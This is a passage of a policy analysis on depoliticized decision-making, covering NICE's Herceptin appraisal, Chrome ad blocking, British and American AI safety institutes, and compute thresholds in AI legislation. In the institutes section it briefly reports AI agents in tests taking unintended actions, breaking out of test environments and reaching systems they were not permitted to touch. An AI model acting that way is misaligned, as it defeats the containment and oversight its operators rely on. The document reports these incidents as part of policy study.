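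Wood concluded that NICE had resisted the pressure, and attributed this to "institutional double glazing", a combination of formal rules and a habit of deference. Under the rules, ministers appointed NICE's chair, but NICE appointed the committee that judged the drug, which put the decision two steps away from the government. The department became one of several consultees once it had referred Herceptin. Officials and ministers also trusted medical expertise and NICE's long-serving managers, and didn't think it was their place to argue about the evidence.

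Emails don't record phone calls or private conversations, as Wood acknowledges. A couple of interviewees suggested that the department may have phoned NICE once about Herceptin and been flatly refused. The interviews also took place more than five years after the events, and several of the people Wood quotes had worked for NICE or the department and so had some reason to remember the process as independent. The finding is plausible, but it rests partly on accounts from people whose conduct was in question.

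Ministers were much less restrained outside the appraisal. Hewitt told trusts not to refuse Herceptin solely because of its cost, and Tony Blair, then prime minister, suggested that they let people use it. In November 2005 NICE announced a faster appraisal process, and Herceptin was the first drug to go through it. The emails about the new process deal with how to announce it and play down Herceptin's part in it. Patients also went to court. Ann Marie Rogers lost her case against her local trust in February 2006 but won on appeal in April. NICE recommended the drug that August. The campaign probably affected how soon NICE looked at Herceptin and certainly affected what some trusts did in the meantime, even if it never influenced the committee.

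The six choices carry over fairly well from drug appraisal to AI safety, although drug appraisal is about how much to pay for a benefit and AI safety is about how much danger to accept. The verdicts in the table are relative to the position before 1999.

| Choice | How it worked for drugs in 2005 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | NICE's published methods set out which health gains and costs to include. | Newly opened |
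| Who has to comply | Ministers chose which drugs to refer, usually on NICE's advice. | Relocated |
| How to measure danger | University researchers estimated the cost per QALY. | Newly opened |
| How much risk to accept | NICE used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. | Newly opened |
| What happens at the line | Trusts had to fund a recommended drug within three months. | Relocated |
| Who may change the rule | NICE had considerable control over its own procedures. | Relocated |

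Three of the choices count as newly opened because doctors and local managers had previously rationed treatment without saying much about it. Wood cites research arguing that NICE politicized rationing by turning an implicit local task into an explicit national one. Wood also treats NICE as a successful case of depoliticization, because ministers stayed out of the appraisal. Both claims can be true, since patients and campaigners had more to argue about even though ministers were less involved in each drug decision.

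### Ministers take back the threshold

The threshold has since moved again. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) announced that ministers would take the power to set it, on the ground that it is "a matter of public policy". NICE would keep control of its other methods. The stated aim was to increase "democratic control and accountability". NICE agreed that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded health service spends overall. Of the 203 people and organisations that answered the consultation, 76% opposed a linked change, under which NICE would no longer have to consult on procedural changes that follow from a ministerial direction.

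In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000–£35,000, so the imaginary drug at £33,000 would now fall within it, although nothing about the drug has changed. The increase was part of a trade deal that kept American tariffs on British medicines at zero, according to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS*. Ministers refused to publish their assessment of the deal's cost, and the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, to investigate. Voters can now hold ministers responsible for the threshold, so it has moved back into the governmental arena. But the long-term cost is hidden, and the public has lost one of its chances to comment.

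Another breast cancer drug, Enhertu, shows how much the route to changing a decision matters. NICE rejected it in 2024. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, intervened in the price talks, but NICE said the companies still hadn't offered a price low enough to justify a recommendation. The charity Breast Cancer Now had also campaigned against the threshold itself, as it recalls in *We respond to the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold changing*. NICE cleared the drug in September 2026, which pharmaphorum attributes to the higher threshold. An analyst who looked only at the 2024 rejection and the minister's failed intervention might have concluded that nobody could change the decision.

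### Ad blockers at two moments

Gamba and colleagues compare ad blocking in 2006–2011 and 2019–2024. In the earlier period, volunteers kept public lists of web addresses that served ads. Anyone could read a list, dispute an entry, or copy the list and run a different version. Browsers let add-ons inspect each request a web page made and cancel the ones that matched the list.

Since 2019 Google's Chrome browser has filtered out the kinds of ads that the Coalition for Better Ads, an industry body, considers unacceptable. Google sells more of this advertising than anyone else and helped found the Coalition. The Coalition gave consumer groups no formal representation and outsiders no way to challenge its standards. Google also redesigned how Chrome add-ons work, in a change called Manifest V3. An add-on must now submit its blocking rules in advance, up to a fixed limit, and the browser applies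 them.

Google argued, with some justification, that the redesign improved security and speed. The old system gave malicious add-ons the same broad powers as useful ones, and researchers had found that about 90% of the blocking rules in the main public list went unused in typical browsing. Developers still disagree about how much blocking ability Chrome users lost. Firefox, however, kept the old system, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there with the same public lists. The volunteers and their knowledge were the same in both cases, so the difference came from who controlled the browser.

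Users can still decide which advertisements they see by changing browser, so that choice has only moved. The decision about what Chrome filters for everyone who stays is close to removed. Chrome users can't get the Coalition to hear a complaint, though a competition authority might still be able to force a change. These judgments also depend on the baseline. Gamba and colleagues start from the years when volunteers were in charge, but a Chrome user today has more control than in the years before ad blockers existed.

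Gamba and colleagues' account of spam filters is a reason not to treat a better product as evidence that people can still challenge it. Inboxes became much cleaner after the large email providers replaced public blocklists with private software, but senders lost most of their ability to find out why a message hadn't arrived or to dispute the criteria. They say their cases don't settle whether the improvement required the loss.

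Gamba and colleagues expect something similar with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside services that Anthropic released in 2024 and donated to a foundation in December 2025. Anyone can propose a change to the standard, but a board of large technology companies controls the foundation's budget and membership rules, and user groups have no formal standing. Gamba and colleagues contrast this with regulators that have to hear objections from the public. The arrangement is fairly closed by that comparison, but it is probably more open than when the standard belonged to Anthropic alone.

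### Common mistakes

The law is often a poor guide to who decides. NICE was legally responsible for the guidance on Herceptin, but its senior managers left the decision to the committee. One non-executive director told Wood that the committee's members would all resign if the chief executive turned up. Someone who read only NICE's procedures would also miss Hewitt's and Blair's messages to the trusts. Practice can also be more open than the law requires. NICE may still consult the public about how to carry out a ministerial direction, and it launched such a consultation in January 2026.

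Whether a decision stays open to challenge depends more on published reasons and a working route of appeal than on whether experts make it. Expertise does discourage some challengers, and deference was half of Wood's explanation for why ministers kept out. But NICE published the comments it received and its responses on its website, and a panel considered a local trust's appeal against the draft guidance on Herceptin before rejecting it. The Coalition for Better Ads based its standards on surveys of ordinary consumers, but outsiders had no way to challenge those standards.

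Different parts of an instrument can also need different verdicts. The claim that ministers have politicized NICE is true of its threshold in 2026 but false of its methods for measuring a drug's benefits, and it leaves out the unpublished assessment of the trade deal. A single verdict on the foundation that runs the Model Context Protocol would also miss a difference, because the foundation publishes discussions about the standard's design but is not required to do the same for its budget.

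### Evidence that would overturn a verdict

A choice counts as relocated rather than removed if even one challenge to it succeeds. For example, if a consumer group persuaded the Coalition to revise a standard, the choice of what Chrome filters would count as relocated. A reasoned reply from someone with the power to change the decision would also be enough, even if they refused to change it, provided the challenger had a right to that reply.

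It is wrong to classify a choice as relocated if the route for challenging it doesn't work, for example because the new decision-makers lack the authority to change anything or reject every appeal without giving reasons. Repeated defeats alone don't prove this, since the challengers may have had weak cases. For Herceptin, phone records showing ministers pressing committee members would mean that the decision had never really left the government.

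A choice no longer counts as hidden if the answer is published, or if there is proof that outsiders could already work it out from public sources. A choice does not count as newly opened if records show that people were disputing it before the instrument existed, and it stops being open if companies move the real decision somewhere the rules don't reach.

Gamba and colleagues also say they would have to revise their general account if users had easily reversed a simultaneous loss of control over a technology's infrastructure, information and goals, or if users had kept up an organised challenge for years without independent infrastructure or information.

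## Government AI safety institutes

Institutional depoliticization requires an appointed body that works at some distance from ministers and has a decision to make. NICE met both conditions when it appraised Herceptin. The British and American AI institutes are much closer to their governments, and neither decides whether a company may release a model.

### Legal form, money and powers

Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is legally part of a ministry. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and what it calls "priority access to top models". That access depends on the companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh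 and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and that only new legislation could change this.

The American body, CAISI, is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

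| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Directorate of a ministry | Division of NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Formal reporting line | To ministers, through the department | To the commerce secretary, through the head of NIST |
| Reports on particular models | Publishes some | Stopped publishing by August 2026 |

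The AP report contrasts CAISSI with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. CAISSI can test AI models, but only if their developers give it access.

### The American institute since 2023

Joe Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023. Leading developers agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with it and to follow the government's guidelines on testing and transparency reports. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing.

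The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the US AI Safety Institute's name in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. By November 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

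In April 2026 the government hired a new director for the center and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. By August the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why.

As the center lost staff, the White House took on a larger role. Until the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had decided for themselves who could use their most powerful models, through the cybersecurity programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating the choice (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). It had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its GPT-5.6 model. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't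 give approvals for private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) treats the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government.

In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials were working with the companies on undisclosed safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc". The administration also finalised a voluntary testing framework that month but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration hasn't said how it will check on them.

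On 8 November AP reported that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the president's staff could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope for such institutions was that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" could serve the public. Others think that a tiny office with no permanent director could only gain from being near the president, who might give it more attention and money.

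There is little evidence so far for either reading. AP relies on two anonymous former officials and gives no example of a finding that the White House changed. The center's reports had also stopped by August, probably before the new arrangement began, so the arrangement alone doesn't explain why. On the other side, the budget was still $10 million in November, and greater influence remained a hope. Both readings could be right, since a center that the president listens to may have more effect on policy and less freedom to tell anyone else what it found.

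Critics complain that the White House may be "politicizing" safety decisions, by which they mean partisan interference. In Hay's sense, moving any decision from an agency to the president's office is politicization. Here the move brought the decision closer to an elected president but let outsiders see less of it than before, although people usually expect such a move to open a decision to public argument.

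### The British institute and the dispute over access

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, around the time of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". His department said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A minister therefore decided which harms the state would study without a vote in Parliament, but he announced the decision openly and had to defend it.

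The British institute had much less control over which models it could access. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without first giving it to the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access.

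*Politico* reported on 24 September that this happened because the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official whose explanation began, "Because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

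The White House had only made a request, but Anthropic had reason to take it seriously. Earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg, the American government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give British testers early access. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so the reason for the reversal is unclear. Counting from the reports about Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted more than a month. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the institute regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper stories.

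The dispute suggests that the institute, unlike an independent central bank, can do its work only with others' permission. Even if British ministers never interfered with its staff, an American official could stop them from testing anything by speaking to an American company. British voters had no say over the official or the company. Their government could complain to Washington, and may have done so successfully, but it had no law to rely on.

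Seven weeks after the reversal, the institute's directors sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter dated 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026). The next day he read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question him a few times a year. Liam Byrne, a committee member, published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In the first passage, the directors write that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They call it "highly uncertain" how far the process will go. In the second, they say they believe, again with a warning about uncertainty, that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

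Both passages describe a danger and leave open what to do about it, so the policy was the prime minister's own. He told the committee that humans had to remain in control of AI and proposed four principles: control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and a commitment to getting the most benefit from the technology. He wanted other countries to discuss them during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

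The letter probably did not surprise Burnham. He said he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking and had been talking to the institute, other leaders and the AI companies. His office posted its announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), at 15:14 on 30 November, and the letter ten minutes later. The timing suggests that the government saw the letter as part of a political launch, though the directors, named in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, may well have chosen every word of it.

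### Formal and practical autonomy

Flinders and Buller warn that politicians can formally hand over a task and still control it in practice, citing Britain's nationalized industries. After 1945, appointed boards ran the coal mines, the railways and the electricity supply. By law, a minister could give a board general directions on the record, while the board handled daily management. Ministers seldom used this power. They preferred to speak privately with the chairman about a price rise or a pay claim, and he had reason to listen because ministers had appointed him and approved his investment plans. In 1968 a committee of MPs complained that ministers were meddling in management and neglecting their proper job of giving broad guidance. When an industry did badly, the public could not easily tell whose decision was to blame.

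CAISSI's informal line to the White House looks fairly similar to the coal board's case. On paper, its staff answer to the head of NIST, and anyone who asked for their instructions would get NIST's documents. But CAISSI only produces findings, while the coal board ran mines. Private pressure on CAISSI's staff could affect which models they test, what they write and who gets to read it, but it couldn't directly stop or permit a model's release.

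The old pattern fits the companies even better. White House officials asked OpenAI to restrict one model and asked both companies to keep other models from the British, while an official denied that the White House approves releases. If a model does harm, the president can say that the company chose to release it. Peter Burnham's remark that distance can increase political control applies here, although the White House created the distance by asking in private and did not need an expert body.

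Britain's institute, by contrast, has almost no formal autonomy but seems to have more in practice. Ministers can rename it, redirect it or cut its budget without changing any law, and it has no equivalent of the rule that let NICE appoint its own drug committee. Yet its staff publish research that is sometimes awkward for the companies and for themselves. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's tests took actions its staff had not intended. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published the results, as the AI minister told Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

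There are also signs of the institute's closeness to government. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The AI minister thanked her for helping to build the institute and for her work on AI Growth Zones, which are areas meant to attract data centres. She was therefore helping both to bring in AI investment and to test the products of possible investors. This may have ensured that someone close to the prime minister understood the test results, and there is no sign that it changed any of them. But a body designed for independence would have kept the two jobs separate.

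A freedom of information request like Wood's, for the British institute's November 2026 correspondence with the prime minister's office, might show whether the directors volunteered their warning or the prime minister's staff asked for it. A similar request in Washington would probably turn up less, because informal arrangements tend to leave few records.

### Whether a body that only advises can depoliticize

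On a strict reading, neither institute can count as a case of depoliticization, because no government has given it the decision to release a model. Companies made that decision before 2023 and still do. The institutes are more like the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks decisions but doesn't make them. However, the Office has a legal duty to publish its forecasts on a regular timetable, and the institutes have no such duty.

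An adviser can still affect who gets blamed. In the same statement of September 2026, Narayan had to explain to Parliament why AI agents at several organisations had broken out of test environments or reached systems they were not supposed to touch. He described the institute as a way to "ground government action and policy in independent evidence", and cited its finding that the length of hacking tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He also listed money for defence programmes, official guidance and a bill on the security of essential services. He did not propose requiring developers to submit their models for testing. A minister in this position can point to the institute when asked what they are doing about the problem, and may find it easier to put off a law.

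That would be a mild form of depoliticization, and it's hard to prove. Proof would require evidence that ministers would have legislated if the institute had not existed, since the government might equally have done nothing.

The letter of 29 November had nearly the opposite effect. It gave the prime minister a reason to raise AI with MPs and to say that "the decisive decisions" were still to come. Once he had read it out, he could hardly claim that nobody had warned him. Byrne immediately asked about Anthropic, which had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company. Advice seems to depoliticize when it reassures people, or when ministers keep it private and cite it as a reason for trust, but opponents can quote a warning that advisers publish.

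### Industry's part in setting the agenda

Another criticism is that the institutes decide what the public argues about. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023), published two weeks after Britain announced its institute, argued that "AI safety" would narrow debate to standards, audits and reporting requirements, and exclude questions about surveillance or about employers using AI to weaken workers. Chen, policy director at the research group Data & Society, compared this to the Truman administration's promise of a "right to safety" to protect Black Americans from white mobs. Drawing on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, he argued that the promise turned a demand to end violence into a project to modernise the police, and that later reformers could complain only about how fairly officials followed procedure.

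The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds that companies helped choose the narrower agenda. It says many of the British and American institutes' standards for checking safety were "set by or done in collaboration with" firms such as Scale AI and Anthropic. It argues that fears of a future catastrophe drew attention away from harms companies were already causing and from laws governments could already enforce.

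There is some evidence for industry's role, but it doesn't fully support the claim. AI Now relies on two announcements, one of the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and the other of a 2025 partnership in which Scale AI would evaluate models. Both concern the American institute, and they show that companies cooperated in testing, but not that they set the standards. Other facts also point to a role for industry. The British institute hires from the leading developers and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that it expects the institute's evaluations to be useful or fairly undemanding. The British prime minister also said that some people in the companies had called for intervention.

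The British institute's stated concerns are national security and public safety, so a trade union worried about automated management would find little in them that applies. But the institute's scope isn't fixed, and it has run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, a subject that matters for elections as well as security.

Defenders of the institutes can reply that the alternative was no public evidence. Before 2023 a developer could decide whether to test its own model and what to tell the public. The British institute has since found that the best freely downloadable models perform on hacking tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Anyone arguing for or against restrictions on such models can use that figure. The institute's testing software, Inspect, is also free, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri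 say several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. Because the companies don't control the software, it meets one of the conditions Gamba and colleagues found for keeping a technology open to challenge. Outsiders still need the companies' permission to test an unreleased model with it.

The reply is fairly convincing for Britain, because critics who want more attention to jobs or surveillance are better off arguing with a public body that has a published agenda than with a company's internal risk team. It is now weaker for the United States, where the body meant to supply the evidence has stopped publishing its reports on particular models.

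Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to do more than test models before release. They suggest, for example, that it help British firms that check AI systems become trusted suppliers and win government contracts. They acknowledge that this would take "a conscious political decision to widen its mandate". The change might make the institute less dependent on the goodwill of American companies, but it would also give the institute an interest in the success of a particular industry and strengthen the case of critics of its ties to business.

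### Verdicts on the six choices

The baseline is early 2023, when developers decided privately whether and how to test their models. The verdicts are as of the start of December 2026.

| Choice | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Newly opened: ministers announced the focus on security and MPs can question it. | Hidden: the government hasn't published its testing framework. |
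| Who has to comply | Hidden: companies volunteer, but the White House can object in private. | Not moved: companies volunteer. |
| How to measure danger | Newly opened: the institute publishes methods, results and software. | Newly opened for general methods, on which NIST consults; hidden for results on particular models. |
| How much risk to accept | Not moved: companies decide. | Not moved: companies decide. |
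| What happens at the line | Not moved: companies decide what to fix. | Hidden: officials ask privately for limits on a release. |
| Who may change the rule | Newly opened: ministers set the institute's mandate and Parliament could give it powers. | Hidden: outsiders can't tell how far the White House directs CAISSI's work. |

No decision in the table counts as removed, because an official or a manager could change each one. Where outsiders can't challenge that person, the main reason is secrecy. If the White House published its requests to the companies, Congress could hold hearings on them. In 2024 the American column would have looked more like the British one, and it could again if CAISI resumed its reports.

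The verdict on compliance is least certain in the British case. The White House dropped its request less than three weeks after *Politico* exposed it. If British officials or the press caused this, outsiders have an effective way to challenge such requests, and the choice is better described as relocated to Washington. If the administration had simply finished its own tests, British testers regained access only because the Americans no longer objected, and the same thing could happen with the next model.

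## Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold fits political scientists' idea of a depoliticizing tactic more closely than a safety institute does. Legislators debate the number once, and developers can then tell whether the law covers a model by comparing its training compute with that number. Officials don't have to accuse a particular model of being dangerous, nor do companies have to prove that their own models are harmless.

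Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, its training compute is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is more than three times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in three American states. European law therefore presumes that the model belongs to the most dangerous class, while California's law on advanced models doesn't treat it as a frontier model. To reach the higher threshold, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters with the same text, or about 42 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters.

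The formula gives only a rough estimate. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula, so one model can take several times as much compute to train as another of the same advertised size. Developers also continue training a model after its main training on text, for example by rewarding it for solving problems, and California's law counts that compute too. A model near a threshold could fall on either side of it, depending on how its developer counts compute.

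### Who drew the lines and who can move them

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It required developers to report to the federal government on the training and safety testing of any model trained with more computation than that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remains in state law.

| Rule | Line | Who can change the number |
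|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The commerce secretary, or the president by a new order |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology |
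| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The legislature, by amending the statute |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | The legislature, by amending the statute |

*AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, reports that no model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed the order. It also finds no strong technical basis for any of the definitions in current law. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the figures in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). European negotiators, who agreed on the AI Act that December, chose a threshold that such a model would cross. The American threshold, set the same autumn, placed no burden on existing developers. Both thresholds are expressed in technical terms, but whether to burden today's largest models or only future ones is a political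 choice.

The EU AI Act's compute threshold is only a presumption. Article 51 covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has them. The developer must notify the Commission, but can argue that its model is less capable than the leading ones. The Commission can reject the argument, and it can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. When it amends the threshold, it is supposed to take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The arrangement therefore combines a rule with delegation to an appointed body, and companies may still have to argue their case in Brussels, though to officials rather than legislators.

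California's rule is less flexible. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can't argue that a model above this threshold should be exempt, and the law doesn't let officials add a model below it. The strictest duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's law originally also had a cost test and covered some smaller models derived from larger ones. Legislators removed both provisions in March 2026 and adopted California's wording. Illinois uses the same definition, as does a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives.

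An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the attorney general redefine by regulation which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained at the time that this would help the law keep up with the technology. The committee's analysis *SB 53* (2025) records that amendments of 5 September 2025 removed this power. The Department of Technology now recommends changes to the Legislature instead, with its first report due by 1 January 2027. Since the committee last approved the bill, legislators had also raised the revenue test from $100 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

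According to the committee's analysis, the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. This was ordinary political bargaining, and anyone could read the result. But the hearing took place only six days after the amendments, and the analysis includes a warning that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions.

Other Californian proposals would have given officials more discretion. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold for models made by further training an existing one. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, has a 10²⁶ threshold that a commission could adjust by regulation. A threshold fixed in statute is harder for lobbyists to raise quietly than one set by regulation, but it is also harder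 for officials to update.

### How many models the lines will catch

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and two of them with more than 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning forecast how these numbers would grow by the end of 2028.

| Line | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

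Kumar and Manning first projected the world's total computing power for AI, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They got this rate by averaging two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and giving the lower one three times as much weight. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They divided this share among large and small models in the proportions they found in data from 2017 to 2023.

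Several of these steps are judgments, as the paper acknowledges, and its database leaves out many less prominent models. The number of models covered by law will also differ from the paper's count. For instance, the European Union doesn't regulate models available only in China, but it may regulate companies that modify somebody else's model. One developer can release many models, so 165 models could come from far fewer companies.

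Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can only estimate how many models are above each threshold now. The research group Epoch AI has projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which is roughly consistent with Kumar and Manning's median. Both forecasts assume that developers will keep making bigger models. If some developers can build frontier models with less compute, fewer models will exceed 10²⁶, even though the models will be no safer.

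Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing. But a developer couldn't be sure whether the law covered its model without knowing a rival's undisclosed compute figure. A moving threshold would also eventually release models of a given size from regulation, even though a model that can help somebody build a weapon doesn't become safer when another company trains a larger one. A fixed threshold has the opposite fault, because it continues to cover models of a given size after they have become commonplace.

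### The dispute over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic said the draft represented proposals it had been advocating since June. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report any imminent danger they found. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

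The government could act on such a report to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The draft would also override some state laws on AI.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him asking on X, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November he argued the costs would burden small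 developers most and give the richest laboratories an advantage. The article puts leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Safety advocates objected instead that the bill was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic soon promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

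Sacks wanted fewer companies to have to comply, while Hashim wanted the government to have more power to act against a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft went further than state law on coverage but gave the government little power to stop a release. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would have strengthened Sacks's objection without addressing Hashim's.

On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less. Developers normally keep this information secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish thought outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the models used. He admitted that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively, but considered the issue too important for continued secrecy. Anthropic had described the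 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

The statement leaves some room for interpretation. In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the line. But McCandlish did say that some of the models below the line "have pushed the frontier of capabilities".

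This weakens the claim that 10²⁵ is a hundred times below the frontier. If a leading model can take less than 10²⁶ to train, the proposed threshold is less than ten times below that model. The figure of 10²⁷ may still be right for other companies' largest models, or for Anthropic's own, but outsiders can't check this without the companies' help.

Sacks's point about costs still holds despite the disclosure. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks the company trains its models more efficiently and more of them would be regulated. But a company worth over a trillion dollars can pay for compliance more easily than a startup can. A revenue test like California's would spare most startups, at least until they grew. That would answer much of Sacks's objection, though the remaining argument would be about revenue instead of FLOP.

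### What the state laws miss

All three state laws apply their duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so they leave out most of this year's Claude models. Anthropic is probably still covered, because a company needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer. But its duties to publish a report with each release and to tell the state about serious incidents apply only to frontier models. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, but doesn't require it.

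A model can become more capable without any increase in the training compute that the law counts. As this happens, the laws cover less of the danger they were meant to address, although no legislator has voted to narrow them.

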